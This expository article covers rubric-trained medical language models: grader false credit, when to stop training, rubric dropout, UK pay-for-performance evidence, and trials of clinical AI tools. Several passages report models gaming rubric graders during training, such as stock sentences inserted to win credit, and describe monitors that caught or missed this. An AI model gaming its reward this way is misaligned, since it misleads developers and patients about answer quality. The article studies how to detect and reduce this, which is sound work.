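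The clinicians' marks can then correct the panel's estimate. Suppose the panel rejects 30 of every 100 newly credited points. The clinicians confirm 90% of the rejections they check, but find that 10% of the points the panel accepted were unearned. That makes 27 of the rejected points and 7 of the accepted points unearned, so the corrected rate of false credit is 34 points in every 100.

Clinicians marking a criterion about factual accuracy should look up any study the answer cites. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) tested whether GPT-4.1 could find errors that the researchers had added to HealthBench answers. When an answer cited a study, GPT-4.1 judged from its training data whether the study was likely to exist. It may reject a recent paper that was not in that data or accept an invented one that sounds plausible.

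Finally, the developer should use the same questions to calculate the false-credit rate at every checkpoint. For *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026), two of the paper's authors marked 664 rubric items by hand, from ten answers at each of ten points in training, and agreed with the grader on 89.3%. This is a partial precedent because the tasks were reasoning tasks and a single overall figure can't show whether the grader's errors became more common as training went on.

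About 100 newly credited criteria per checkpoint are enough to detect a rise like the one from 39% to 65%, since the margin of error is about 10 points. Detecting a rise from 15% to 21% would take more than 600 criteria per checkpoint, and even more if many come from the same answers. The panel can mark that many, while the clinicians focus on a smaller sample and on every critical item, such as the advice to get urgent care.

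Reviewers should also compare answers to the same question from early and late in training. Wang and colleagues tested automatic monitors on the logs of their six exploited runs. Monitors that examined individual training steps missed the exploitation in all three medical runs, while an AI agent that compared answers from different stages of training detected it in all six runs. A kind closing sentence looks harmless in one answer but is much easier to recognise as a trick when it appears in nearly every answer from step 100 onwards.

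## Stopping training and changing the criteria

A developer who finds that a model is exploiting a criterion can stop training, rewrite the criterion or drop it. The QOF provides evidence on dropping criteria. The UK has ended payment for many QOF indicators since 2004, and recorded care usually fell soon afterwards. Unlike a general practice, a model does not change once training ends, so the risks come from training too long on a criterion and from further training without it.

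### Recorded care after payment ended

Ho and colleagues had enough data on 31 indicators to estimate the effect of ending payment for them. The table shows how far the median indicator was from its earlier trend, in percentage points.

| Type of indicator | One year after payment ended | Three years after |
|---|---|---|
| Simple process | −16.0 | −18.0 |
| Complex process | −36.6 | −46.1 |
| Intermediate outcome | −8.0 | −12.7 |
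| Treatment | −3.2 | −2.8 |
| **All indicators** | **−10.7** | **−12.8** |

These losses are larger than the gains when payments began, but the two sets of indicators differ. For 14 groups of similar indicators with data on both changes, the median gain three years after payment began was 1.4 points, and the median loss three years after it ended was 3.9. The losses are also easier to interpret, because scores had been steady before payment ended.

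An indicator's score before payment ended had almost no correlation with the later change in that score. A payer who drops an indicator because nearly every practice meets it therefore can't assume that practices will keep meeting it.

*Quality of Care in the United Kingdom after Removal of Financial Incentives* (Minchin, Roland and colleagues, 2018) used records from 2,819 English practices to compare 12 indicators whose payments ended in 2014 with six whose payments continued. All 12 fell in the first year, while the other six hardly changed. Recorded lifestyle advice for patients with high blood pressure fell by 62.3 percentage points. The Jersey Evening Post reported that all 12 were still down after three years.

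Scotland ended all QOF payments in April 2016 but continued to collect some of the data for three years, while England kept paying. *Estimated impact from the withdrawal of primary care financial incentives* (Morales, Minchin and colleagues, 2023) compared Scotland with England on 16 indicators. It also counted patients whom practices would have excepted, so a change in exceptions can't explain the results.

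| Indicator | Scotland, 2013–14 | Scotland, 2018–19 | Change relative to England |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care plan for serious mental illness | 64.9% | 24.3% | −40.2 |
| Foot screening in diabetes | 80.0% | 64.4% | −22.8 |
| Blood pressure below the limit (high blood pressure) | 79.0% | 65.2% | −13.7 |
| Blood sugar below the loosest limit (diabetes) | 78.2% | 75.6% | −5.0 |
| Influenza vaccination (chronic lung disease) | 81.4% | 72.4% | −3.4 |
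| Drugs to prevent blood clots (heart disease) | 91.7% | 90.1% | −1.4 |

The last column allows for earlier trends in both countries, so it doesn't equal the difference between the first two. After three years, Scotland had fallen significantly behind on 10 of the 16 indicators, but on none of the five treatments.

In Tower Hamlets, a deprived part of east London, practices could swap the QOF for a local scheme without losing money, and 29 of 36 did. The local scheme still paid for 33 of the 77 QOF indicators, monitored 23 without paying for them and dropped the other 21. Tzortziou Brown, Hayre and Ford (2024) examined 16 of the 77 indicators in *Opting out of the Quality and Outcomes Framework (QOF)*. In the practices that left, scores fell significantly on four of the five dropped indicators, five of the six monitored ones and all five that were still paid for, so monitoring did not prevent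 a fall. The researchers suggest that the new scheme may have disrupted practices' administration, which would explain why scores fell even on the paid indicators.

The comparison is weak because practices chose which scheme to join and only seven stayed in the QOF. Exceptions also distorted it. The practices that left reported reviewing 80% of their new cancer patients, and those that stayed reported 97%. When the researchers counted the excepted patients too, the figures were 63% and 62%.

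### Lost care or lost records

The Scottish scores fell least on measures whose data enter a patient's record automatically, such as prescriptions and laboratory results. Scores for blood pressure and care plans can fall without any change in care, because the QOF doesn't count a blood pressure reading that a doctor writes in the free-text notes, and it counts a care plan only if someone ticks a box. Morales and colleagues conclude that ending payment probably had a small negative effect on care itself.

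Changes in recording can't explain all of the declines. After the 2014 withdrawals, thyroid testing for patients with an underactive thyroid fell by 12.1 points in the first year. These tests reach the record automatically, so practices probably did fewer of them. Cholesterol control in heart patients fell by 10.7 points, but some of that fall may reflect missing tests, which count as failures.

Some indicators did not fall after payment stopped. Morales's team describes a study of eight such indicators, which lost their payment between 2004 and 2012, but seven of them remained partly rewarded through another indicator. Practices no longer earned points for measuring heart patients' blood pressure, for example, but they still earned points for controlling it, which requires a measurement. The team also cites a trial on alcohol screening in which the benefit of 12 weeks of training and support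 lasted nine months, while the benefit of payment did not.

### Whether a model keeps a habit that no longer pays

A model keeps no records apart from its answers, so if it stops telling parents when to seek urgent care and the grader marks this correctly, the lower score reflects a real loss of advice. But once a developer stops training and releases the model, it needs no further reward, and discarding the rubric does not change its answers.

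If training continues after a criterion is removed, GRPO neither encourages nor discourages the habit that the criterion rewarded, so the habit may survive for a long time. A length penalty in the reward makes the habit more likely to disappear, because leaving out an unrewarded sentence raises the score. A penalty for drifting from the base model could also remove the habit if the base model never had it. These are predictions from how the reward works.

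The experiments on rubric training described so far don't directly test stopping training or changing the criteria. Mahmoud's and Wang's teams kept the same criteria throughout each run, and *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) hid criteria for only one training step at a time. Some indirect evidence suggests that training with one aim can damage what a model learned earlier. In the ConRub-Med project, rubric training lowered accuracy on a difficult medical examination by about five points.

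A developer can test how dropping a criterion affects a particular model by repeating the Scottish comparison. The developer continues training two copies of the same saved version for the same number of steps, one with the criterion and one without it. An outside grader then marks both copies on that criterion. The same design works for later training with a different aim, such as shorter answers or a new specialty.

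### A signal for when to stop

The training reward is a poor guide to when to stop. In all four main runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, it peaked at the last or second-to-last check, even when the score from the three-model panel had peaked much earlier. Scoring every checkpoint with the panel is expensive, so Mahmoud's team proposes the self-internalization gap, which requires only the model's own probabilities.

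The developer first puts the rubric in the model's instructions and has it write ten answers to each of 300 questions. The next step is to calculate how probable those same answers are for the model with the rubric in view and without it. At first they are much less probable without it. As the model learns to do unprompted what the rubric asks for, the difference shrinks:

gap = average of (log-probability per token without the rubric − log-probability per token with the rubric)

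Suppose a typical token has a probability of 0.50 with the rubric and 0.40 without it. The gap is ln 0.40 − ln 0.50, or −0.22. If training raises the probability without the rubric to 0.45, the gap becomes −0.11. At zero, the rubric would make no difference to the token's probability. Training should stop when the gap no longer moves towards zero.

Within each run, the gap followed the panel's score closely, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 training steps of each other. With larger models and the weak grader, the peaks coincided for the 14-billion-parameter model and were 75 steps apart for the 32-billion one. Choosing the version with the best gap gave a panel score at most 0.13% below that of the best available version, while choosing by training reward gave a score between 0.45% and 1.81% below it. Stopping on time therefore improved the panel's score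 only slightly in these runs, though it reduced computing costs.

The gap would be misleading if it shrank because the answers written with the rubric got worse. Mahmoud's team checked for this in the weakly graded runs. In the medical run, the panel scored those answers between 0.75 and 0.83 throughout, at least 0.45 above the model's ordinary answers. Answer length doesn't explain the result either, because it grew most in the runs where the gap stalled.

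A more serious limit of the signal is that it can't show when the rubric rewards the wrong things. In the medical run with the strong grader, the gap kept closing until the end, yet judges without the rubric preferred the base model's answers by a wide margin. The gap can show that a model has stopped learning to meet the rubric's criteria, but a developer still needs people to compare whole answers to check the criteria themselves.

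A peak is also visible only after it has passed, so the developer has to save versions during training. A reasonable rule is to stop after 100 steps without a new best value and go back to the best saved version. Buyers usually can't calculate the gap themselves, because that requires the model's probabilities at each stage of training, but they can ask how the supplier chose the final version.

### Hiding criteria at random

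Rubric Dropout tries to make long training less harmful. At each step, the program hides a random share of the criteria, always keeping at least three, and calculates the reward from the rest:

reward at this step = weight of the kept criteria that the answer meets ÷ weight of all the kept criteria

The program uses the same reduced rubric for all 16 answers to a question, since otherwise GRPO would be comparing scores based on different criteria. It draws a new selection of criteria at the next step. The grader already marks the whole rubric, so the method requires no extra grading.

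Hiding criteria at random may slow the learning of a trick that satisfies one heavily weighted criterion, though Yang and colleagues offer this only as an intuition. Suppose two answers each lead the rest of their group by 4 points, one because of a single criterion worth 4 points and the other because of four criteria worth 1 point each. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being hidden, the first answer loses its whole lead half the time and the second only one time in 16. Their average leads stay equal, but the first answer's lead is much less reliable. By the same reasoning, hiding criteria should do less to discourage a habit that gains a little on many criteria, such as writing longer answers.

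The team trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on medical and science rubrics, with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger grader, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded answers to questions outside the training set. The researchers tracked the stronger grader's score, the gap between the two graders, the share of criteria with false credit, and the reward on the full training rubric. The table shows the medical results for the eight-billion-parameter model, tested on HealthBench Hard. All columns except the first are averages over steps 400 to 600.

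| Training | Stronger grader's highest score | Stronger grader's later score | Gap between graders | False credit | Training reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full rubric | 31.2 | 28.2 | 40.3 | 40.4 | 98.0 |
| About 30% hidden | 30.9 | 29.2 | 38.7 | 38.9 | 97.8 |
| About 50% hidden | 31.5 | 30.1 | 38.4 | 37.2 | 97.6 |
| Reweighted | 31.0 | 27.0 | 40.2 | 42.2 | 97.7 |

With the full rubric, the stronger grader's score peaked at about step 240 and then declined, while the training grader's score kept rising to 72%. Hiding half the criteria prevented much of the decline but barely changed the peak. A developer who stops training near the peak therefore gets about the same quality with the full rubric, so hiding criteria is most useful when the developer can't tell when to stop.

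Hiding 60% of the criteria gave a later score of 27.7, slightly worse than hiding none, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered enough of a good answer. The reweighted run used a simplified version of POW3R, a method that gives more weight to criteria on which the model's answers differ. Its late score was the lowest of the medical runs at this model size. Dropout did better in science, with a gain of 7.0 points for a model of the same size.

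The medical gains are small compared with the variation between runs. For the four-billion-parameter model, hiding half the criteria produced a later score of 26.2, which was 3.0 points higher than with the full rubric. A second run with the same settings scored 23.1, slightly lower than with the full rubric. Most of the other settings were run only once.

Ordinary dropout works less well when criteria are near-duplicates. If three criteria cover the same requirement, hiding each with a 50% chance hides all three only one time in eight. Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and hides them together. It scored higher than ordinary dropout in all six comparisons, by 0.8 to 2.8 points. The largest gain was on the same four-billion-parameter model for which the earlier pair of runs had the opposite result.

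A medical developer should hesitate to hide the criterion on urgent care in half of training steps. Giving each criterion its own dropout rate, with zero for those that must always count, seems safer for medicine. Yang's team mentions this option but did not try it.

### Rewriting criteria and retiring them

Dropout can't add criteria that are missing from the rubric. Mahmoud's team cites the argument that a rubric written before training can miss faults that appear only as the model changes. Some methods therefore revise the rubric during training, for example by drawing new criteria from differences between pairs of answers. Another approach adds permanent criteria against known tricks, such as self-praise meant to impress the grader. Mahmoud's team suggests updating its own rubrics in this way but did not test it.

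Revising a criterion makes scores from before and after the change harder to compare. If the average reward falls from 0.70 to 0.62, the answers may be worse or the new wording may be stricter. To deal with this problem, NHS England gives an indicator a new identifier whenever its wording or time limits change. A developer can do the same and also regrade saved answers from before the change using the new wording. A separate set of test criteria should never be revised.

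The QOF's designers have revised it heavily. By early 2024, it had 76 indicators in England, about half the original number. The King's Fund explains that 32 were suspended that April, with practices paid according to their earlier results. NHS England then retired all 32 permanently to reduce bureaucracy, as set out in *Changes to the GP Contract in 2025/26*. They were worth 212 points, or about £298 million. NHS England moved most of the points to nine indicators on preventing heart disease and stroke, and practices had to reach higher levels on these for full payment.

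NHS England imposed further changes to the scheme for 2026/27 after general practitioners' representatives rejected the contract offer, according to the BMA's *Quality and outcomes framework (QOF)*, a guide from the doctors' trade union. A new diabetes indicator counts a patient only if the practice has carried out all eight recommended checks within a year. One of these, the foot examination, previously had its own indicator. The changes also merge the separate blood pressure targets for heart disease and stroke, and raise the threshold for full payment for stroke risk assessment in patients with an irregular heartbeat from 90% to 95%.

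Practices can also earn points for improving childhood vaccination from a low level. On one indicator, the ordinary payment starts at 86%, so a practice that rose from 50% to 60% used to earn nothing. It now earns 5 of the 18 points. GRPO doesn't need this rule because it rewards progress from any starting point.

GRPO also weakens the case for retiring a criterion that nearly every answer meets. While every answer about the feverish baby recommends urgent care, that criterion has no effect on training. If one answer later omits the advice, it scores lower and training corrects the lapse. Retiring a critical criterion like this one would remove that safeguard and save the developer only a little grading, whereas a payer that keeps an indicator every practice meets has to keep spending money on it.

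Better reasons to retire a criterion are that it is wrong, that its guideline has changed, or that another criterion already requires the same thing. When a guideline changes, retiring the criterion is not enough, because the model has learned the old advice and may keep giving it until training rewards the new advice or penalises the old.

### Choosing between the changes

The table lists common signs and the decision for each. The 100-step limit comes from Mahmoud's experiments on small models, so a developer should adjust it after a trial run.

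| Sign | Decision | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| The outside panel's score or the self-internalization gap has not improved for 100 steps | Stop and return to the best saved version | Have clinicians compare it with the base model |
| The rubric score still rises, but people without the rubric prefer earlier answers | Stop and add the missing criteria before training again | Repeat the comparison on new questions |
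| False credit for one criterion keeps growing | Rewrite the criterion, splitting it if it has several parts | Mark saved answers with the new wording |
| One stock sentence satisfies the criterion in nearly every answer | Rewrite it to require something specific to the patient | Read answers to very different questions |
| The criterion is wrong or its guideline has changed | Retire it and reward the correct advice | Test whether the old advice still appears |
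| Another criterion already requires the same thing | Retire the duplicate | Train one copy with it and one without |
| Nearly every answer meets it, and a lapse could be dangerous | Keep rewarding it | Count the failures at every checkpoint |
| Nearly every answer meets it, and a lapse would do little harm | Stop rewarding it but keep it under watch | Restore it if the score falls by more than chance would explain |

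## Testing whether a higher score means healthier patients

A developer can write a complete rubric and mark the answers accurately without knowing whether a higher-scoring model makes patients healthier. Finding out requires data on patient outcomes, which hardly anyone has collected for models trained on rubrics. The closest evidence comes from studies of whether hospitals with better process scores have fewer deaths, and whether patients do better when they or their clinicians use a language model.

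### What the score would have to predict

Medical researchers often use a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that stands in for an outcome that is rare or slow to appear. Blood pressure, for example, is a surrogate for stroke. A drug trial that measures blood pressure can finish in months with a few hundred patients, while one that counts strokes may need thousands of patients and several years.

A treatment can improve a surrogate and still increase deaths. People who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die, so in the 1980s doctors gave many of them drugs that suppress those beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial compared two of the drugs with a placebo in patients whose extra beats the drugs were known to suppress. Of the 755 patients taking the drugs, 63 died, compared with 26 of the 743 taking the placebo.

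A rubric score is a surrogate too. To validate it, researchers would have to show that differences in score between models predict differences in what happens to patients. Each data point would be a comparison of two models, preferably from a randomised trial, and the researchers would fit a line through the points:

difference in patient outcome = a + b × difference in rubric score

For a good surrogate, the slope b is clearly above zero, the intercept a is close to zero and the points lie near the line. If a is far from zero, models with equal scores have different effects on patients, so something outside the rubric matters. If the points are widely scattered, the score may be right on average but of little use for choosing between two models. Suppose each extra 10 points of score goes with one more correct decision about urgent care per 100 users, but individual comparisons vary around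 that trend by 3 decisions either way. A buyer would need a difference of more than 30 points to be fairly sure that the higher-scoring model was better for patients.

Finding that patients who received one model's higher-scoring answers recovered more often wouldn't validate the score, although this is much easier to check. People with colds tend to get good answers and nearly all recover, while people with chest pain and several illnesses may get weaker answers and do worse. The score would then predict recovery even if nobody followed the advice.

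The comparisons also have to include models trained on the rubric. A high score may reflect good medical knowledge in models that weren't trained on it, but training can make the score a less reliable sign of that knowledge. In the September 2026 study of weighted sums, training a model to imitate answers chosen by rubric score improved its main decisions, but training it to raise its score made those decisions worse.

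No published study appears to have validated a medical rubric in this way. Doing so would take several trials with the same rubric and the same outcome, and the result would apply only to that use. For example, a score that predicts whether parents take a feverish baby to a doctor might not predict whether diabetic patients control their blood sugar.

### Process scores and deaths in American hospitals

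Hospitals have provided a partial test of the same idea. *Relationship Between Medicare's Hospital Compare Performance Measures and Mortality Rates* (Werner and Bradlow, 2006) examined 3,657 American hospitals using ten of the process measures that Medicare published, such as giving aspirin to heart attack patients. It compared hospitals at the 75th percentile of performance with those at the 25th. The risk-adjusted death rate within 30 days of a heart attack was 0.6 percentage points lower in the higher-scoring hospitals, and the differences for heart failure were even smaller.

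If the measured care caused the whole difference, it would save one life for about every 170 heart attack patients, a worthwhile benefit. But hospitals' death rates differed by much more than this, so the process scores explained little of the variation. They would have been little help to a patient choosing a hospital for the best chance of survival.

The measured treatments could still have helped patients. Suppose a drug prevents two deaths per 100 patients treated, and one hospital gives it to 98% of the right patients while another gives it to 92%. The drug works well, but this difference in its use changes the gap between the hospitals' death rates by only 0.12 percentage points. Staffing, surgical skill and the speed of treatment can easily matter more. Likewise, a criterion that two models meet almost equally often can't explain much of any difference between their patients' results,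 however important it is.

A comparison between hospitals also can't show what happens when one hospital raises its score. The Premier hospitals raised their scores, but their death rates fell no faster than those of other hospitals.

### AI Consult in 39,849 visits

The best evidence on language models comes from Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers see most of the patients. They have a three-year diploma in medicine and often work without a senior colleague to consult.

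When the officer finishes a section of the medical record, such as the diagnosis or the prescriptions, Penda's AI Consult uses a language model to check it and return one of three colours. Green means no concern, yellow offers advice the officer can open or ignore, and red produces a warning the officer must acknowledge before continuing. The officer makes every decision. The model was GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model, with instructions that included Kenyan guidelines and examples of each colour.

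*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to 106 clinicians who worked with or without an AI decision support tool. Physicians rated errors in the records of these visits.

| Type of error | Relative reduction with AI Consult | Visits needed to avoid one error |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 32% | 11.3 |
| Investigations | 10% | 27.8 |
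| Diagnosis | 16% | 18.1 |
| Treatment | 13% | 13.9 |

These effects are large. One fewer treatment error in every 14 visits would mean about 29,000 fewer visits with such errors at Penda each year. But when Penda called patients afterwards, 3.8% of the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other patients, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Korom's team also had language models rate the visits for errors. GPT-4.1's ratings showed a 22% reduction in treatment errors, compared with 13% in the physicians' ratings, and a 19% reduction in diagnostic errors, compared with 16%. A developer who used only GPT-4.1's ratings would have overstated the reduction in treatment errors by about two thirds.

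The share of visits in the AI group that began with a red warning fell from 45% to 35% during the study. Korom and colleagues take this as a sign that clinicians were improving their own practice. Missing vital signs triggered a red warning, so some clinicians probably started measuring them more reliably. Others may have learned what to write to avoid a warning. Penda and OpenAI staff co-wrote the study, and its main results came from written records. A trial with independent follow-up of patients was therefore the obvious next step.

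### The randomised trial of AI Consult

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) reports the results of that trial. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with the tool (52 officers) or without it (51). Between April and July 2025 they enrolled 9,691 patients, who did not know which group their officer was in. The main analysis covers 9,347 of them, because the researchers lost contact with 90 and excluded 254 who had seen more than one officer.

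The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. Treatment counted as a failure if the patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription or death. Research assistants telephoned patients on days 3 and 14, and two members of a panel of six Kenyan family physicians then independently judged each reported event. Neither the assistants nor the physicians knew which group a patient was in.

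| Result | Without the tool | With the tool | Adjusted odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure within 14 days | 2.0% | 2.2% | 0.77 (0.55–1.08) |
| Rating of the recorded diagnosis | – | – | 1.74 (1.28–2.36) |
| Rating of the note's completeness | – | – | 1.68 (1.24–2.27) |
| Rating of the treatment plan | – | – | 1.71 (1.25–2.34) |
| Correct antibiotic use in patients with fever | 46% | 42% | 0.86 (0.48–1.55) |
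| New diagnosis of high blood pressure in adults | 5.5% | 4.7% | 0.85 (0.67–1.08) |
| Hospital admission or death | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.77 (0.30–1.94) |

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and an odds ratio compares the odds in two groups. A ratio below 1 for treatment failure favours the tool, as does a ratio above 1 for the physician panel's ratings of records from 2,000 visits. An odds ratio of 1.7 is substantial, because it would raise a 50% chance of a good rating to 63%.

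The tool therefore improved physicians' opinion of the written care, but the trial did not show that it reduced treatment failure. Patients in both groups were equally satisfied, and the median consultation took 11 minutes in each. The panel attributed none of the 33 hospital admissions and deaths to the tool, though a trial of this size could easily miss a rare harm.

The tool may still be worth its price. Running the model cost about $0.04 per patient, and adjusted antibiotic costs were $0.15 per patient lower in the group that used it. The $0.04 excludes the staff and software needed to introduce the tool.

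### Why the raw and adjusted results disagree

There were 102 failures among 4,693 patients with the tool and 94 among 4,654 without it. The raw odds ratio is about 1.08, meaning slightly higher odds of failure with the tool. After adjusting for differences between clinics and between individual officers, the ratio is 0.77, which suggests the odds of failure were nearly a quarter lower with the tool.

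The trial randomised officers, and the two groups' patients were spread very unevenly across the clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the tool and 401 saw one without it. At the Pipeline clinic, 90 saw an officer with the tool and 585 saw one without it. If patients at some clinics were more likely to have a treatment failure, the raw comparison partly reflects where the officers worked. An invented example with two clinics shows how this can reverse a result.

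| Clinic | Failures with the tool | Failures without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 75 of 3,000 (2.5%) | 32 of 1,000 (3.2%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 12 of 1,000 (1.2%) | 48 of 3,000 (1.6%) |
| **Both** | **87 of 4,000 (2.2%)** | **80 of 4,000 (2.0%)** |

Patients do better with the tool in both clinics, but they appear to do worse overall because three quarters of the tool group attend the clinic with sicker patients. This is Simpson's paradox. Differences between officers can have the same effect, because a few busy officers with many failures can dominate the raw total.

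An uneven split most likely caused the reversal in the Kenyan trial, but confirming this would require the number of failures for each clinic and officer. The adjusted figure is the better estimate because it compares similar settings. It also comes from the trial's main statistical model, so the researchers did not choose it after seeing an unwelcome raw result. When they also adjusted for factors such as age, diagnosis and the officer's experience, the odds ratio was 0.72, with an interval from 0.50 to 1.03.

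The tool came out ahead in 14 of the 16 clinics, but some of that agreement is built in, because the statistical model that produced these estimates pulls each clinic's result towards the average. The 90 patients lost to follow-up add a little more uncertainty, because 61 were in the tool group and 29 in the other. Each group had about 100 failures, so even a few more among the missing patients could change the estimate noticeably.

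### Possible reasons for the missing benefit

The simplest explanation is that the trial was too small. Agweyu and colleagues planned it to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%, which is a large effect for a tool that only gives advice. The interval runs from a 45% reduction in the odds of failure to an 8% increase. In absolute terms, they estimate 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to 1 more. A modest benefit is possible, but a large one is unlikely.

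Many patients had common conditions that would have improved whatever the officer did, as Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. Better decisions can help only the minority whose recovery depends on them. Penda's care was also good before the trial, with regular audits and feedback, so a similar tool might achieve more in clinics with weaker care.

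Fourteen days of follow-up may have been too short to show a benefit, particularly for long-term conditions such as high blood pressure. But longer follow-up could show one only if the two groups received different treatment. Among patients newly diagnosed with high blood pressure, 17% started treatment in the tool group and 24% in the other group. The difference could be due to chance, but it gives no reason to expect fewer strokes later in the tool group.

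Officers also often did not fully follow the advice. The panel reviewed 1,000 red warnings and judged 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel thought 72% of the officers' decisions about whether to follow it were unjustified. A more persuasive tool might therefore help more patients, but officers would also follow more of the 4% of warnings that were unsafe or inappropriate to some degree.

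The notes may have improved more than the care, since officers could copy the tool's suggestions into the record and the panel rated the record. Similarly, recorded care under the QOF sometimes improved because practices wrote more down. The trial found no clear improvement in prescribing antibiotics or malaria drugs, or in diagnosing high blood pressure or malnutrition. Some of these comparisons were small, with only 315 patients in the one on antibiotics for fever, so they don't rule out better care. Still, these results make it risky to treat the odds ratios of about 1.7 as a direct measure of the care patients received.

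The trial compared officers who had AI Consult with officers who didn't, and the tool used GPT-4o, a general model following instructions. It therefore didn't test whether a model trained on medical rubrics would help patients more. Penda could test this by randomly assigning officers to versions of AI Consult that use either GPT-4o or a rubric-trained model and are otherwise identical. The difference between two models is probably smaller than the difference between a model and none, so this trial would need even more patients.

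### How many patients a trial needs

The number of patients needed depends on how common the outcome is and how large a change the trial should detect. For a conventional trial with an 80% chance of detecting a real change, the usual formula is:

patients per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the proportions of patients with the outcome in the two groups. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% false alarm rate, and the 0.84 to the 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Detecting a fall in treatment failure from 2.0% to 1.5% requires 7.84 × 0.0344 ÷ 0.000025, or about 10,800 patients per group.

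That assumes the trial randomises individual patients. The trial in Kenya randomised officers, and patients of the same officer tend to have similar results, so each additional patient adds less information. The intracluster correlation measures this similarity. With 91 patients per officer and an assumed correlation of 0.01, the trial needs 1 + 90 × 0.01 = 1.9 times as many patients, or about 20,500 per group.

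| Outcome | Change to detect | Patients per group, randomised individually | Patients per group, 91 per officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment plan rated appropriate | 60% to 70% | 350 | 670 |
| Treatment failure, halved | 2.0% to 1.0% | 2,300 | 4,400 |
| Treatment failure, reduced by a quarter | 2.0% to 1.5% | 10,800 | 20,500 |
| Hospital admission or death, reduced by a quarter | 0.4% to 0.3% | 54,700 | 104,000 |

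The first row shows why studies so often find better ratings but not healthier patients. A few hundred cases can be enough to detect a statistically significant difference in ratings, but detecting one in outcomes may take tens of thousands. The last row is consistent with the power simulations that Agweyu's team cites, in which detecting modest changes in such events takes more than 100,000 cases.

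A trial with 20,500 patients per group would need about 450 officers in total, more than four times as many as the Kenyan trial had. Having each officer see more patients is a poor substitute for adding officers, because if each saw 182 patients instead of 91, the multiplier would rise from 1.9 to 2.8 and the trial would need about 30,300 patients per group.

A chatbot that talks directly to patients has an advantage here because researchers can assign each user separately. A company with millions of users could recruit 21,600 of them quickly. Finding out what happened to them afterwards would be harder, since seriously ill people may be the least likely to answer a questionnaire.

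### Chatbots for anxiety and depression

Mental health trials need fewer patients than trials that count treatment failures, because every participant has a symptom score but only a few have a treatment failure. *Generative AI Chatbot Shows No Postpartum Mental Health Benefit* (Gallagher, 2026) reports the results of Norell and colleagues' trial of Rosie, a chatbot for pregnant women and new parents. The trial included 400 people from racial and ethnic minority groups in the United States. Half received access to Rosie and half joined a monthly children's book club.

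After 12 months, the Rosie group scored 0.10 points higher on a 21-point anxiety scale and 0.23 points lower on a 27-point depression scale. Both differences are tiny and could be due to chance. The intervals are consistent with a benefit of at most about one point on either scale. Emergency visits, postnatal check-ups, contraception and sleep did not clearly differ either.

Like the QOF indicators that started near 100%, the participants had little room to improve. Their median scores at the start were 2 for anxiety and 3 for depression, so most had few symptoms. The book club also included contact with staff on request, which may have helped the comparison group. People in the Rosie group earned $0.50 for each question they asked, up to $45, so the 98% who asked at least one didn't necessarily want its help.

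Among participants who were pregnant when they joined, those who had Rosie reported 40% more complications than those who didn't. This may be chance, because the trial measured many outcomes and the difference did not appear in a second analysis. It could also reflect real harm, or women who learned more about warning signs may have reported more of them. A larger trial should test these explanations.

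A trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot, had a more encouraging result. It included 210 adults with significant symptoms of depression or anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. According to Gallagher, depression scores fell by 6.13 points after four weeks with Therabot and by 2.63 points among people on a waiting list. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) highlights an average 51% reduction in symptoms among participants with depression, but that figure only compares symptoms before and after treatment. Judging by the waiting list, roughly two fifths of the overall 6.13-point drop would probably have happened without Therabot.

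The remaining 3.5 points are still a good result. But being on a waiting list can discourage people from seeking other help, making the treatment look better than it is, and the trial followed participants for only eight weeks. Therabot's success is compatible with Rosie's failure because the trials differed in patients, purpose, comparison group and length. Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI May Help Reduce Anxiety in Young Adults* covers another randomised trial with favourable findings from April 2026. The trial's researchers see such chatbots mainly as an early step or an addition to other care.

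A small pilot of Rosie in Spanish would have looked like a success without its comparison group, a book club. *Rosie en Español, a Chatbot-Delivered Intervention for Spanish-Speaking, US-Based Latina Mothers* reports that anxiety fell by a statistically significant 2.00 points among the 15 mothers who used the chatbot, but it also fell by 1.46 points among the 13 in the book club. The difference between the groups was about half a point and far from statistically significant.

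### Ordinary users and AMIE's first clinic

Even an excellent answer can fail to help if the user leaves out an important symptom or misunderstands the advice. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) tested this with 1,298 people in the UK. Each participant read a description of a medical problem, then named a likely condition and chose what kind of care to seek. Some used one of three language models, and others used whatever source they would normally choose.

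| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right kind of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the full description | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the same models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The people using the models did no better than those using their normal sources. Neither medical knowledge tests nor conversations with simulated patients predicted this failure. This is a serious problem for rubric-trained models because language models wrote most of HealthBench's conversations, and developers such as NAVER train on simulated consultations. The three models in the study (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are now old, and newer ones may ask better questions. The participants were also acting out a scenario, and real patients may know their symptoms better or be too frightened to describe them well.

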